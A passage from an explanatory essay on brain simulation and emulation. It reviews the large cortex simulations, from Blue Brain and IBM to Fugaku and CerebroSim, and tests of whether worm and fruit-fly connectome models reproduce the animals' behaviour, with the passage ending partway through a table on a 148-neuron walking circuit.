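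Zador compares deciding how much biological detail to copy to building a car by studying an existing one. The builder should copy the engine and wheels but can ignore the thread count on the bolts, whereas a mechanic repairing that car needs the right bolt. AGI researchers are in the builder's position, and medical researchers are in the mechanic's. The analogy assumes that the builder already knows which parts matter, and Zador admits that his own views rest largely on gut feeling and scientific taste.

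Druckmann is much less sure that current evidence justifies modeling neurons simply. A neuron can have a few dozen of some 200 to 300 types of ion channel, and methods for measuring where they are have hardly improved in 20 years. Even detailed models treat the movement of calcium crudely. He suspects neuroscientists gave up on single-neuron detail partly because it was too hard to study, without showing that it was unimportant. But he would be extremely surprised if a working model of human intelligence contained much biophysical detail, because engineers could get the same effects more efficiently in other ways.

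The two disagree about how much is known but expect much the same engineering result. Druckmann still favours studying the brain from the bottom up, because he thinks attempts to work out its functions directly have made little progress beyond the early stages of sensory processing.

Hanson argues for emulation on the grounds that neurons are simple. Emulation only needs a model of what each type of cell does. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* on Overcoming Bias, he bets that cells are simpler to model than whole brains, partly because much of a cell's complexity serves purposes other than computation, such as fighting infection.

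The ELM results support Hanson's view of cells, since a few thousand parameters, vastly fewer than leading language models use, can imitate a cell. But developers could build those language models without understanding them, because training found the parameters. An emulation would also need the right settings for billions of individual cells, which researchers would have to get from a scan.

### Plasticity, neuromodulators and glia

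The debate about dendrites mostly concerns how a neuron responds over milliseconds, whereas learning takes much longer. Zador describes the general rule for plasticity as fairly simple: a synapse changes with the activity of the two cells it connects and with signals from outside. A common way to write this is

Δw = η·M·h(pre, post)

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate, h depends on the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and M is an outside signal. Zador expects this to take only a few operations per spike at each synapse, though he thinks the exact rule may be hard to get right.

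The rule for strengthening synapses may also vary within a single cell. Mesa describes simulations by Eilif Muller's team in which synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes to strengthen. Distant synapses could strengthen without any spike if enough of them were active together. A point neuron has no near or far synapses, so it can't reproduce this difference unless a modeller sorts its synapses into two groups with a rule for each. That would still be far simpler than computing the currents in every branch.

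*Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that synapses keep forming and disappearing even in adults, so a connectome records only one moment. Strong stimulation can lead to new synapses within minutes, but prolonged high activity tends to remove synapses, which helps keep the network stable. Researchers cannot yet predict exactly where or when a synapse will form, so models have to treat its formation as partly random.

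Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how many neurons respond or learn. They are one source of the signal M. They can also change what a fixed circuit does. For example, the thirty-odd neurons of a crab's stomatogastric ganglion produce different rhythms under different neuromodulators. Zador considers neuromodulation the brain's main form of global signalling but thinks it adds little computation, because a model can send one value to many cells. An error in that value could still affect everything the network learns, so neuromodulators may matter greatly to a model's behaviour even though they add almost no computation.

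Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, which supply neurons with nutrients, insulate axons and clear away neurotransmitters. Zador thinks they are important in disease but unlikely to matter much for computation. A counterexample came in 2019, when researchers reported that glia in larval zebrafish add up evidence that the fish's swimming isn't moving it forward, then make it stop trying. A programmer could imitate this with a running total, but would first have to know that the glia were doing it.

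### Testing for a cut-off at the neuron

Scale separation at the level of the neuron would mean that a small set of variables per cell can predict what the network does. The set could be larger than a point neuron's single voltage, and even twenty memory variables per cell would be a usable cut-off. Three kinds of experiment could provide strong evidence for or against this separation.

| Experiment | Evidence for a cut-off | Evidence against it |
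|---|---|---|
| Fit small models to living neurons that receive natural inputs | A model with a few dozen variables predicts the spikes to within the cell's own variability | The model has to keep growing as the inputs become more natural |
| Replace detailed neurons with small models in a simulated circuit that performs a task | The circuit performs the task equally well, including with unfamiliar inputs | Performance collapses, even after retuning the connections |
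| Let the detailed and simplified circuits learn for simulated weeks | They acquire the same skills and keep them | They drift apart unless the model tracks separate dendrites or molecules |

The ELM neuron is encouraging evidence for the first row, but its inputs were random and its target was a simulation. Losonczy's results are a reason to take the third row seriously. Evidence against a cut-off would be a serious setback for simplified brain emulation but a smaller one for AGI, because a machine can learn differently from a brain. The second and third experiments also require a detailed simulation that can already perform a task, so researchers have some behaviour to preserve when they simplify its neurons.

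## What the largest brain simulations have produced

Neuroscientists have been running large, detailed simulations of the cortex for about twenty years, long enough to compare the results with the forecasts. Some have been useful to science, but none has shown anything like general intelligence. How much this counts against the method depends partly on what each simulation left out.

### The Blue Brain Project

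Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to find out how the cortex works by rebuilding it cell by cell. In July 2009, he told the TED Global conference that it was possible to build a whole artificial human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years", Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'* for BBC News. Markram said it would be especially useful for finding treatments for mental illness, and that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to give a talk. He may have been joking about the hologram, but a simulation that could give a talk would have to do far more than one used to test drugs. By July 2009, the project had simulated elements of a rat's brain, New Atlas reported.

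Its best-known result came in October 2015, when Markram, Muller and colleagues published *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They digitally rebuilt about 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that processes touch in a two-week-old rat. They had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, but only 2,052 were stained well enough to classify, and they traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. Software filled the volume with about 31,000 varied copies of the traced cells, which fell into 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and electrical behaviour.

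The team had no connectome of this tissue, so they used software to predict the wiring. The software found places where one cell's axon passed close to another's dendrite, then kept only as many of these contacts as measurements of real axons and connected pairs of neurons allowed. This gave about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses. Markram and colleagues then compared the model with experiments they had not used to build it. They report that it reproduced a range of findings from brain slices and living animals without being adjusted to fit them.

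The main new finding came from changing the level of calcium in the fluid around the simulated neurons, which affects how likely a spike is to release neurotransmitter. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that slight changes produced patterns across the whole circuit that nobody could have predicted from single neurons, including slow waves of synchronised activity. The circuit switched sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised firing. Markram and colleagues suggest that the cortex works near this switching point and can therefore change how it processes information. This is more speculative than the finding itself, because nobody gave the simulated circuit a task.

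In 2019, when Markram's ten years ended, the project was still working on the mouse. For August of that year, the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists a first draft of the rules for how neurons connect in the mouse neocortex. The team used them to generate 88 billion synapses among 10 million neurons, far fewer than a human brain has.

The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. By its own count, its results include over 18 million lines of code and around 300 papers. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit foundation, took over its work in 2025 and runs virtual laboratories where researchers can build and simulate brain tissue.

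The Blue Brain Project's leaders declared "mission accomplished". Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that this meant overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automatically reconstructing mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. The models represent average tissue rather than any particular animal, and are simpler for regions that researchers know less about. This is a substantial scientific result, but very different from what Markram forecast in 2009.

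Some of the project's best evidence appeared after it closed. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a rat cortex model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times larger than the 2015 one. The researchers set the properties of each cell and synapse from laboratory measurements and did not change them later to improve the behaviour of the whole network. They adjusted only ten numbers, all describing input from the parts of the brain they had left out.

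With one group of settings, this model reproduced five published experiments on rodents. The team used two of those experiments to calibrate the model, so the other three are more independent tests. Where data were missing, the team used measurements from mice for rats, from adults for juveniles, and from one part of the touch cortex for the rest. The journal *eLife* rated the findings "valuable" and the evidence "solid", both middling to good grades on its scale.

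### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009, a few months after Markram's forecast, an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion point neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reports that it ran on 147,456 processors, and in the headline the magazine credits IBM with simulating "All of the Cat Brain".

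Markram, whose own project had begun as a partnership with IBM, wrote to the company's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He complained that the model neurons had no branches or realistic ion channels, and said the simulation was nowhere near as complex as an ant's brain.

Markram was right that a network with as many neurons as a cat's cortex is not a cat's cortex, but adding dendrites and ion channels would not have made it one. The IBM network did nothing that a cat does, even though its synapses could change with activity. It lacked the specific wiring of a cat's brain and a cat's body and experience. Blue Brain's cells were far more realistic, but its simulated cortex also lacked an animal's specific wiring, body and experience.

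### The Human Brain Project

Markram next planned a much larger simulation. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* describes the goal as a complete simulation of the human brain and compares it to a flight simulator. In 2013 the European Commission adopted the plan as one of its flagship research projects, the Human Brain Project, with an expected budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

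In July 2014, just after the project's leaders cut cognitive neuroscience from its core plans, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter of protest. Hundreds more signed it later. The signatories thought the project had become too narrow and was likely to miss its goals. They demanded a transparent review of its science and management by independent experts. If the review did not lead to major changes, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on a wider range of neuroscience. They also threatened to boycott the part of the funding open to outside partners.

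In March 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism and recommended new management and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. By then the project's board had decided to dissolve the three-person executive committee that included Markram. The project then focused more on shared tools and data. Its final budget was €607 million, about two-thirds of it from the European Union.

When the project ended in 2023, its researchers had published over 3,000 papers and more than 160 free digital tools, according to Technology Networks. They had also built EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data, models and software. Healthcare in Europe's *Neuroscience project completes 10-year runtime* says the platform will stay open to researchers. The project also supported NEST, a simulator for networks of spiking neurons. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* reports that NEST is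 now part of SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of programs for comparing processors.

The Human Brain Project did not produce a complete simulation of the human brain. This is only weak evidence that such a simulation is impossible, because the project changed direction after about two years, and much of the 2014 protest was about priorities and management. It is stronger evidence that the original schedule was unrealistic. Even if the project had spent all ten years and €607 million as Markram wished, it would not have had a map of the synapses in a human brain, because nobody had a method for making one.

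### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest detailed simulation so far ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. A team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model covers 86 connected regions and takes its cell properties and wiring from the Allen Institute's databases, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

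Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025). The computer needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Arkhipov said that simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He thought that a simulation of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine.

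Arkhipov cautioned that a model can run on a supercomputer without being complete or accurate. This one had no plasticity, so it could not learn. It also lacked neuromodulators and a detailed representation of what the animal senses. Arkhipov said researchers need far more data to add these parts well, although they could start testing rough versions now. The Allen Institute published a video of the simulated cortex in its resting state, in which the cells are active but the model isn't doing a task.

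### Jülich's plans for JUPITER

Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany wants to simulate a network as large as the human cortex on JUPITER, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team has shown a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run there. The published tests were smaller: in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran at most 230 million point neurons with 2.59 trillion synapses on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The JUPITER figure is an extrapolation to a network with almost 90 times as many neurons.

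To estimate what larger networks would need, Golosio and colleagues had four GPUs each build one share of a much bigger network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. This measured memory use and set-up time but did not simulate any activity. The wiring was random because the purpose was to test the software. They also ran a more realistic model of 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons. Simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds, and the new method cut the time to build the network from 686 seconds to 56.

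Tangermann quotes Diesmann telling *New Scientist* that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". Larger models have a technical advantage. In a small piece of simulated cortex, most of the synapses should come from neurons outside the piece. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, which used part of Blue Brain's later model, replaced this missing input with random noise. In a network the size of the whole cortex, far more of each cell's input can come from other simulated cells, so researchers can study how distant areas affect one another.

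Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex was more sceptical. He said that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

### CerebroSim

In September 2026, a Chinese team simulated a network the full size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, 2026). (The lead author is Guangnan Feng, not the Jianfeng Feng who defended whole-brain simulation as a route to AGI.) An earlier model, the Digital Brain, had the same number of neurons but about half as many synapses.

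The team started with brain scans, which cannot show individual neurons or synapses. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks called voxels and gave each one a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. An average voxel in the cortex got almost 900,000 neurons. To connect the voxels, they used a type of scan that follows the movement of water along bundles of axons. If w_ij is the strength of the connection that the scan shows from voxel i to voxel j, the probability that a connection leaving i goes to j is

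P_ij = w_ij / Σ_k w_ik

For example, if voxel i has connections of strength 6, 3 and 1 to three others, the software sends about 60% of voxel i's outgoing connections to the first, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. The scan does not show which neurons in those voxels should connect, so the software chooses them at random. It also draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve.

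The synapses stay fixed throughout the run because Feng and colleagues did not think there was enough biological evidence to model plasticity reliably across the whole brain. To save memory, CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time it fires instead of storing them. It does this by running a random number generator from the same starting value, which produces the same synapses every time. This works only because the synapses never change, whereas a network that learned would have to store what it had learned.

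The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire models, with random background input to keep them active. Feng and colleagues simulated the brain at rest in a normal and an epileptic condition, and show the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million. These neurons fired steadily in the normal condition, but the excitatory ones fired more irregularly and in clusters in the epileptic condition. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of such simulations seems not to match the signals in real brain scans, and they hope better models of blood flow will resolve this.

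CerebroSim is impressive as computer engineering. It ran almost four times as fast on four times as many nodes, which is hard to achieve when every neuron may send spikes to thousands of others. It sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, only about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used, because moving data takes much longer than the arithmetic. The paper gives the computing time but not the length of brain activity simulated, so readers can't work out how much slower than real time the simulation ran.

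The Fugaku run allows a better check on estimates of the computing power that detailed models need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the run. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, which works out to about 26 billion operations per neuron. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, much closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22 than to the figure for neurons with five compartments.

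| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (2009) | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point | Statistics from experiments |
| Markram and colleagues (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | Compartments | Cell shapes and measured limits |
| Isbister and colleagues (2026) | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | Compartments | Cell shapes and data on links between regions |
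| Fugaku mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartments | Allen Institute databases |
| Golosio and colleagues, largest run (2025) | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Random |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Statistics from brain scans |

### What neuroscientists gained

The most practical benefit is that researchers can run experiments that would be difficult or impossible in an animal. The Allen Institute expects researchers to use the mouse cortex model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages networks before symptoms appear. These are still mostly plans. Modelling a disease that develops over years will require plasticity, and a simulation that runs 32 times slower than real time would take 32 years to simulate one year.

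Seizures are a more realistic target because they last seconds or minutes. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, one of the Human Brain Project's most advanced medical tools, builds a model of a patient's brain from scans to help surgeons find where seizures start. French hospitals have tested it in a clinical trial. It models the average activity of whole regions instead of individual cells, and this simpler approach suits the problem because surgeons need to know which region to remove.

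Detailed models have a clearer advantage for questions about cells. Isbister and colleagues rewired their model to follow rules that other researchers had found with electron microscopes, such as the tendency of one type of inhibitory neuron to connect near the cell body. Compared with the original wiring, inhibitory neurons were more strongly inhibited, and excitatory cells responded more to a stimulus in the upper layers and less in the deeper ones. Nobody could rewire a living cortex this way, but experimenters can look for the effects the model predicts.

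A simulation can also test the methods neuroscientists use. An electrode often picks up several neurons at once, and software has to work out which spike came from which cell. Researchers know the right answer in a simulation, which nobody does in a living brain. Isbister and colleagues cite a study that used their model to measure how mistakes in this sorting distort conclusions about what a group of neurons represents.

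Some of Blue Brain's results may help researchers simplify their models. *Timeline and Achievements* describes Neuron_Reduce, a tool from 2020 that speeds up simulations by turning a complicated model neuron into a simpler one with much the same responses. In 2022 the project and its collaborators published a plasticity model that matched data from several kinds of pyramidal cell with a single set of parameters. If that holds more widely, the learning rules for the cortex may be simpler than the variety of its cells suggests.

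In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people, rather than by simulating cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful. The team plans to spend five years collecting the data, so this approach can't be compared with detailed simulation for some time.

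### Why size was not enough

CerebroSim has about 34,000 times as many neurons as Spaun but does none of Spaun's eight tasks. Spaun can do them because its designers chose its connections for that purpose. CerebroSim's connections follow the large-scale anatomy of a brain and were not designed for any task.

Training makes a language model useful without changing its size. A brain simulation would likewise need either the connections of a brain that has already learned or a way to learn its own.

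This is a reason to distrust headlines that measure progress towards AGI by the number of simulated neurons. It is a weak argument against brain emulation, because no serious defender claims that randomly wired neurons would think. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on scanning a real brain in enough detail to recover its connections and their strengths. The recent simulations make one of their assumptions more plausible by showing that existing computers can hold and run a network of point neurons as large as a human brain. They don't show whether point neurons are detailed enough or whether anyone can get the right data.

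Defenders could also reply that statistical wiring might be a reasonable start. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or less than 800 megabytes of information. That is far too little to specify each of 100 trillion synapses, so a baby's brain must also get much of its wiring from general rules and chance. But evolution selected rules that produce a brain able to learn, whereas CerebroSim's rules come from the thickness and direction of axon bundles in a scan. Researchers would have to find better rules, add plasticity and give the simulation something to learn from, and they don't yet have the data for the first two.

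The other option is to copy an individual animal's connections, synapse by synapse. None of the simulations in the table did that, so their lack of intelligent behaviour is little evidence of what a faithful copy would do.

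## Whether a copied wiring diagram behaves like the animal

Small animals offer the fairest test of copying a brain synapse by synapse, because researchers have complete wiring diagrams for some of them. If the wiring is enough, a model built from it should behave like the animal without being trained or programmed to. Models of worms and flies have reproduced some reflexes and signals this way. They have not produced coordinated behaviour without added training or programming, which accounted for most of the visible behaviour in several well-known demonstrations.

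### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues recount how John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work, tracing neurons with coloured pens through printed microscope images. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. Home computers can easily simulate a network of this size, so computing power doesn't limit worm models.

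OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, combines simulated neurons with a simulated body. Its worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, sends signals both ways. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and drives a body with 96 muscles. Its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Neither simulated worm sleeps, searches for lost food, or learns which smells to avoid, as real worms do.

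The 1986 map doesn't show whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how each cell responds to its inputs. Electrical recordings could supply some of this, but to make them experimenters have to cut open and immobilise a worm, and they can record from only a few cells at a time. OpenWorm's modellers therefore estimated many ion-channel values from other species. BAAIWorm's developers checked their cell models against recordings from five neurons and assigned values to the rest according to their functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the zigzag depends on this fitting as well as on the wiring.

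Some of the worm's signals bypass the wiring. Its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can travel between cells without a synapse. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from predictions based on anatomy, because of signalling outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

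Adjusting a model until it behaves correctly can fail to find the missing values, as Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They studied a rhythm from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order to move the stomach. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and simulated more than 20 million versions with different cell properties and synapse strengths. About 4 million versions (20%) produced a similar rhythm, and about 450,000 (2.2%) matched real animals on all 15 of the team's measures. Some of these had almost identical rhythms but very different synapses and ion currents.

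A model that produces the right rhythm can still fail to emulate a particular animal, because with the wrong parameters it may respond differently when the temperature changes or someone adds a drug. Producing only the rhythm is easier, since hundreds of thousands of parameter settings will do.

### Running the fly's brain

The adult fruit fly is a harder animal to copy, with about 140,000 neurons in its brain, but its connectome comes with more information. Software can predict which neurotransmitter each neuron releases from the electron microscope images, which usually indicates whether its synapses excite or inhibit. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used these predictions in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, which treats every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit:

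τ_m·dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,  τ_s·dg/dt = −g

The input from synapses, g, fades with a time constant τ_s of 5 milliseconds. The voltage v responds more slowly, with a τ_m of 20 milliseconds. It rests at v₀ = −52 millivolts, and the cell fires at −45. When a neuron fires, it changes the g of each neuron it connects to by

Δg = s·n·0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses in that connection, and s is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit. With these values, one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at once.

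The team activated simulated taste neurons and recorded which other neurons responded. The model predicted which neurons respond to sugar and water and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the feeding motor neurons fire, a prediction the team tested by activating those neurons with light in living flies. When the team activated simulated touch neurons from the antennae, the activity spread to a small circuit that controls grooming. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

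Shiu's team had to add the signs of the synapses (excitatory or inhibitory) and the electrical properties of the cells, which it took from earlier models and recordings. The only value it set itself was the 0.275. Because it chose this value to make sugar activate the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, that response isn't independent evidence, though the other predictions are. The simulated neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Asimov Press notes that the model did not fly, socialise, sing or learn.

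In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) simulated tens of thousands of neurons from 64 cell types that the fly uses to detect motion. The connectome determined which cells connected and with how many synapses. The team used deep learning to adjust 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each cell type responds, until the network could estimate motion in videos. They didn't train it on recordings of neurons, but its predicted activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

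The task defined what the circuit should achieve, and the wiring greatly restricted how it could do so. This worked because the researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion. They could not train a region in the same way without knowing its function.

### Eon's virtual fly and the digital sphinx

A model needs a body to turn neural activity into behaviour. Several teams use NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) points out that modellers often have to guess values that are hard to measure experimentally, such as how much force an actuator produces.

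In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes how the team, which includes Shiu, combined existing models: Shiu's brain model, the motion-vision network from Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly's body.

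In this system, the wiring carried signals from virtual food and dust to a few descending neurons, which send commands from the brain to the body. The team chose by hand which of these neurons to read and how strongly each one affected speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The visual system was "decorative", with little effect on what the fly did. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's movement from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. This is a reasonable way to study steering, but the fly's lifelike walk came from the controllers, not the connectome. The company warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce the fly's full behaviour.

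Bingni Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting a worm's brain to a fly's body, a model they called a digital sphinx. They sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The body walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs. The team called the model biologically meaningless and argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm connectome. According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had approached Brunton and a colleague in early 2025 about working together, but the collaboration never happened.

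The sphinx shows that realistic movement is poor evidence for a realistic brain when a trained network sits between the two, but wiring may still matter. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained controller whose internal connections came from the fly's brain with a version whose connections were shuffled, keeping the number each neuron had. On the sharpest turns, the connectome version was off by 8.3 degrees on average, the shuffled version by 13.6, and an ordinary neural network with more parameters by 13.9.

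Those results suggest that fly wiring is a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body, but they are weaker evidence of how a fly controls it. Jin and colleagues treated neurons that release glutamate as excitatory, whereas these neurons are inhibitory in other fly models. Their controller walked well anyway, so training may have compensated for errors in the model's biology.

### Smell without training

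The 2024 connectome covered only the brain. Two newer ones add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow a signal from sensory neurons to motor neurons. BANC comes from a female and MaleCNS from a male, and each has roughly 160,000 neurons.

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues ran BANC with Shiu's equations and values, without any training. In their first tests, which didn't include a body, they stimulated 15 pathways whose effects biologists already know, using criteria for success they had written down in advance. Seven pathways passed, including those for responses to sweet and bitter tastes and one for turning. A pathway usually passed if it supplied at least about 2% of its target neuron's input.

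The model's failures showed what the connectome leaves out. When something approaches a fly quickly, a cell called the giant fibre triggers a jump. It activates the jump muscle's neuron largely through electrical connections called gap junctions, which the connectome does not record. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two cells, and in the model the signal stopped there until the team added an electrical connection by hand. The model's response to smell was too strong. Any odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, which represent smells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The team got a realistic response by reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

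They then put the network in a body and wrote two rules to connect them. One turned odours and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. The other used the leg motor neurons to set the size of each step, and turned the fly according to which side smelled stronger. It multiplied this turn by the valence, a number from the network that measured how strongly its smell-processing neurons favoured approach over avoidance. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources, compared with 18% after the team shuffled the wiring. Minnick and colleagues concluded that navigation needs the measured wiring.

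A month later, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt this system and tested the rule separately from the network. The table gives the average number of odour sources reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Original | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Smell-learning centre removed | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, odour rule off | not tested | 1.9 |
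| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning centre removed, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

With the rule off, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. A fly with shuffled wiring did about as well as one with real wiring when the valence was fixed. The network therefore signaled that the smell was good, while the handwritten rule set the fly's direction. The rebuild scored lower than the original and missed the accuracy standard Muñoz Arias had set in advance, but the pattern is clear. It also fits the original paper, in which Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence in a smaller test and restored the damaged fly's ability to reach food. They acknowledge that they did not show that the connectome computes the turn.

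Minnick and colleagues also made the fly learn by weakening certain synapses whenever a simulated punishment signal arrived. After training, it turned away from an odour it had approached before. But in the unadjusted network, punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were always active. The fly learned to link the odour with punishment only after the team corrected the overactive synapses.

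### Two flies with engineered muscles

Muñoz Arias also ran both connectomes in simulated bodies and labelled every part that did not come from the wiring.

| Behaviour | What the wiring did | What Muñoz Arias added |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Sugar on the mouthparts extended the proboscis in every run | Taste sensors and actuators |
| Resisting a push | Leg sensors activated motor neurons that opposed the movement | Joint sensors and actuators |
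| Leg rhythm | Leg circuits oscillated as rate units, but not as spiking neurons | A smooth command signal |
| Walking | Descending neurons set the speed and direction | A controller that coordinated the six legs |
| Escape | An approaching disc activated escape neurons in the male | A detector that signalled take-off |
| Flight | Descending neurons changed the lift and turned the fly | A trained controller that kept it upright |

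Without the added controllers, neither connectome could hold the body up, walk on six legs or fly stably. Muñoz Arias suggests that the models lack accurate synapse strengths, neuromodulators and most gap junctions, and that the simulated body may not move quite like a real one. Simple reflexes were much more robust. Resistance to a push survived 39 of 40 changes to the actuators, which included replacing the muscles with geared motors.

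The feeding response survived when Muñoz Arias swapped connections among neurons of the same type, but it almost disappeared when he kept the connections and shuffled their synapse counts. A modeller might therefore be able to describe the feeding circuit by its cell types and the strength of the connections between them, without tracking individual partners. The leg reflex depended more on individual partners, and in most tests it weakened when they changed.

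The two flies also differed. Only the male network signalled take-off, and its balance organs activated the flight muscles far more strongly than the female's did. With only one animal of each sex, nobody can tell whether such differences come from sex, individual variation or errors in the maps. They are a reason to test a result on more than one connectome before treating it as true of flies in general.

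### A walking rhythm from 148 neurons

If a task needs only part of a connectome, a modeller can leave out the rest. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on another team's simulator, which models 4,604 neurons from a male fly's nerve cord as rate units. Stimulating one descending neuron makes the simulated motor neurons oscillate, as they would in walking. The other team had already cut this network to 148 neurons: the stimulated one, all 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons.

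Mahdavi and colleagues tested the small circuit on 32 random sets of cell parameters that they had not used in their search. A circuit passed if its rhythm scored at least 0.5 on the original team's scale. The loss in the table is the average fall in that score compared with the full network.

| Neurons kept | Number | Average loss | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated neuron and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
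| Same, plus the three interneurons | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| Any one of the three removed | 147 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| One of the three replaced by its twin on the other side | 148 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The three, plus a fourth interneuron | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| The three, plus 73 random neurons | 221 | 0.009–0.024 | 32 of 32 |
| 76 random neurons instead of the three | 221 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

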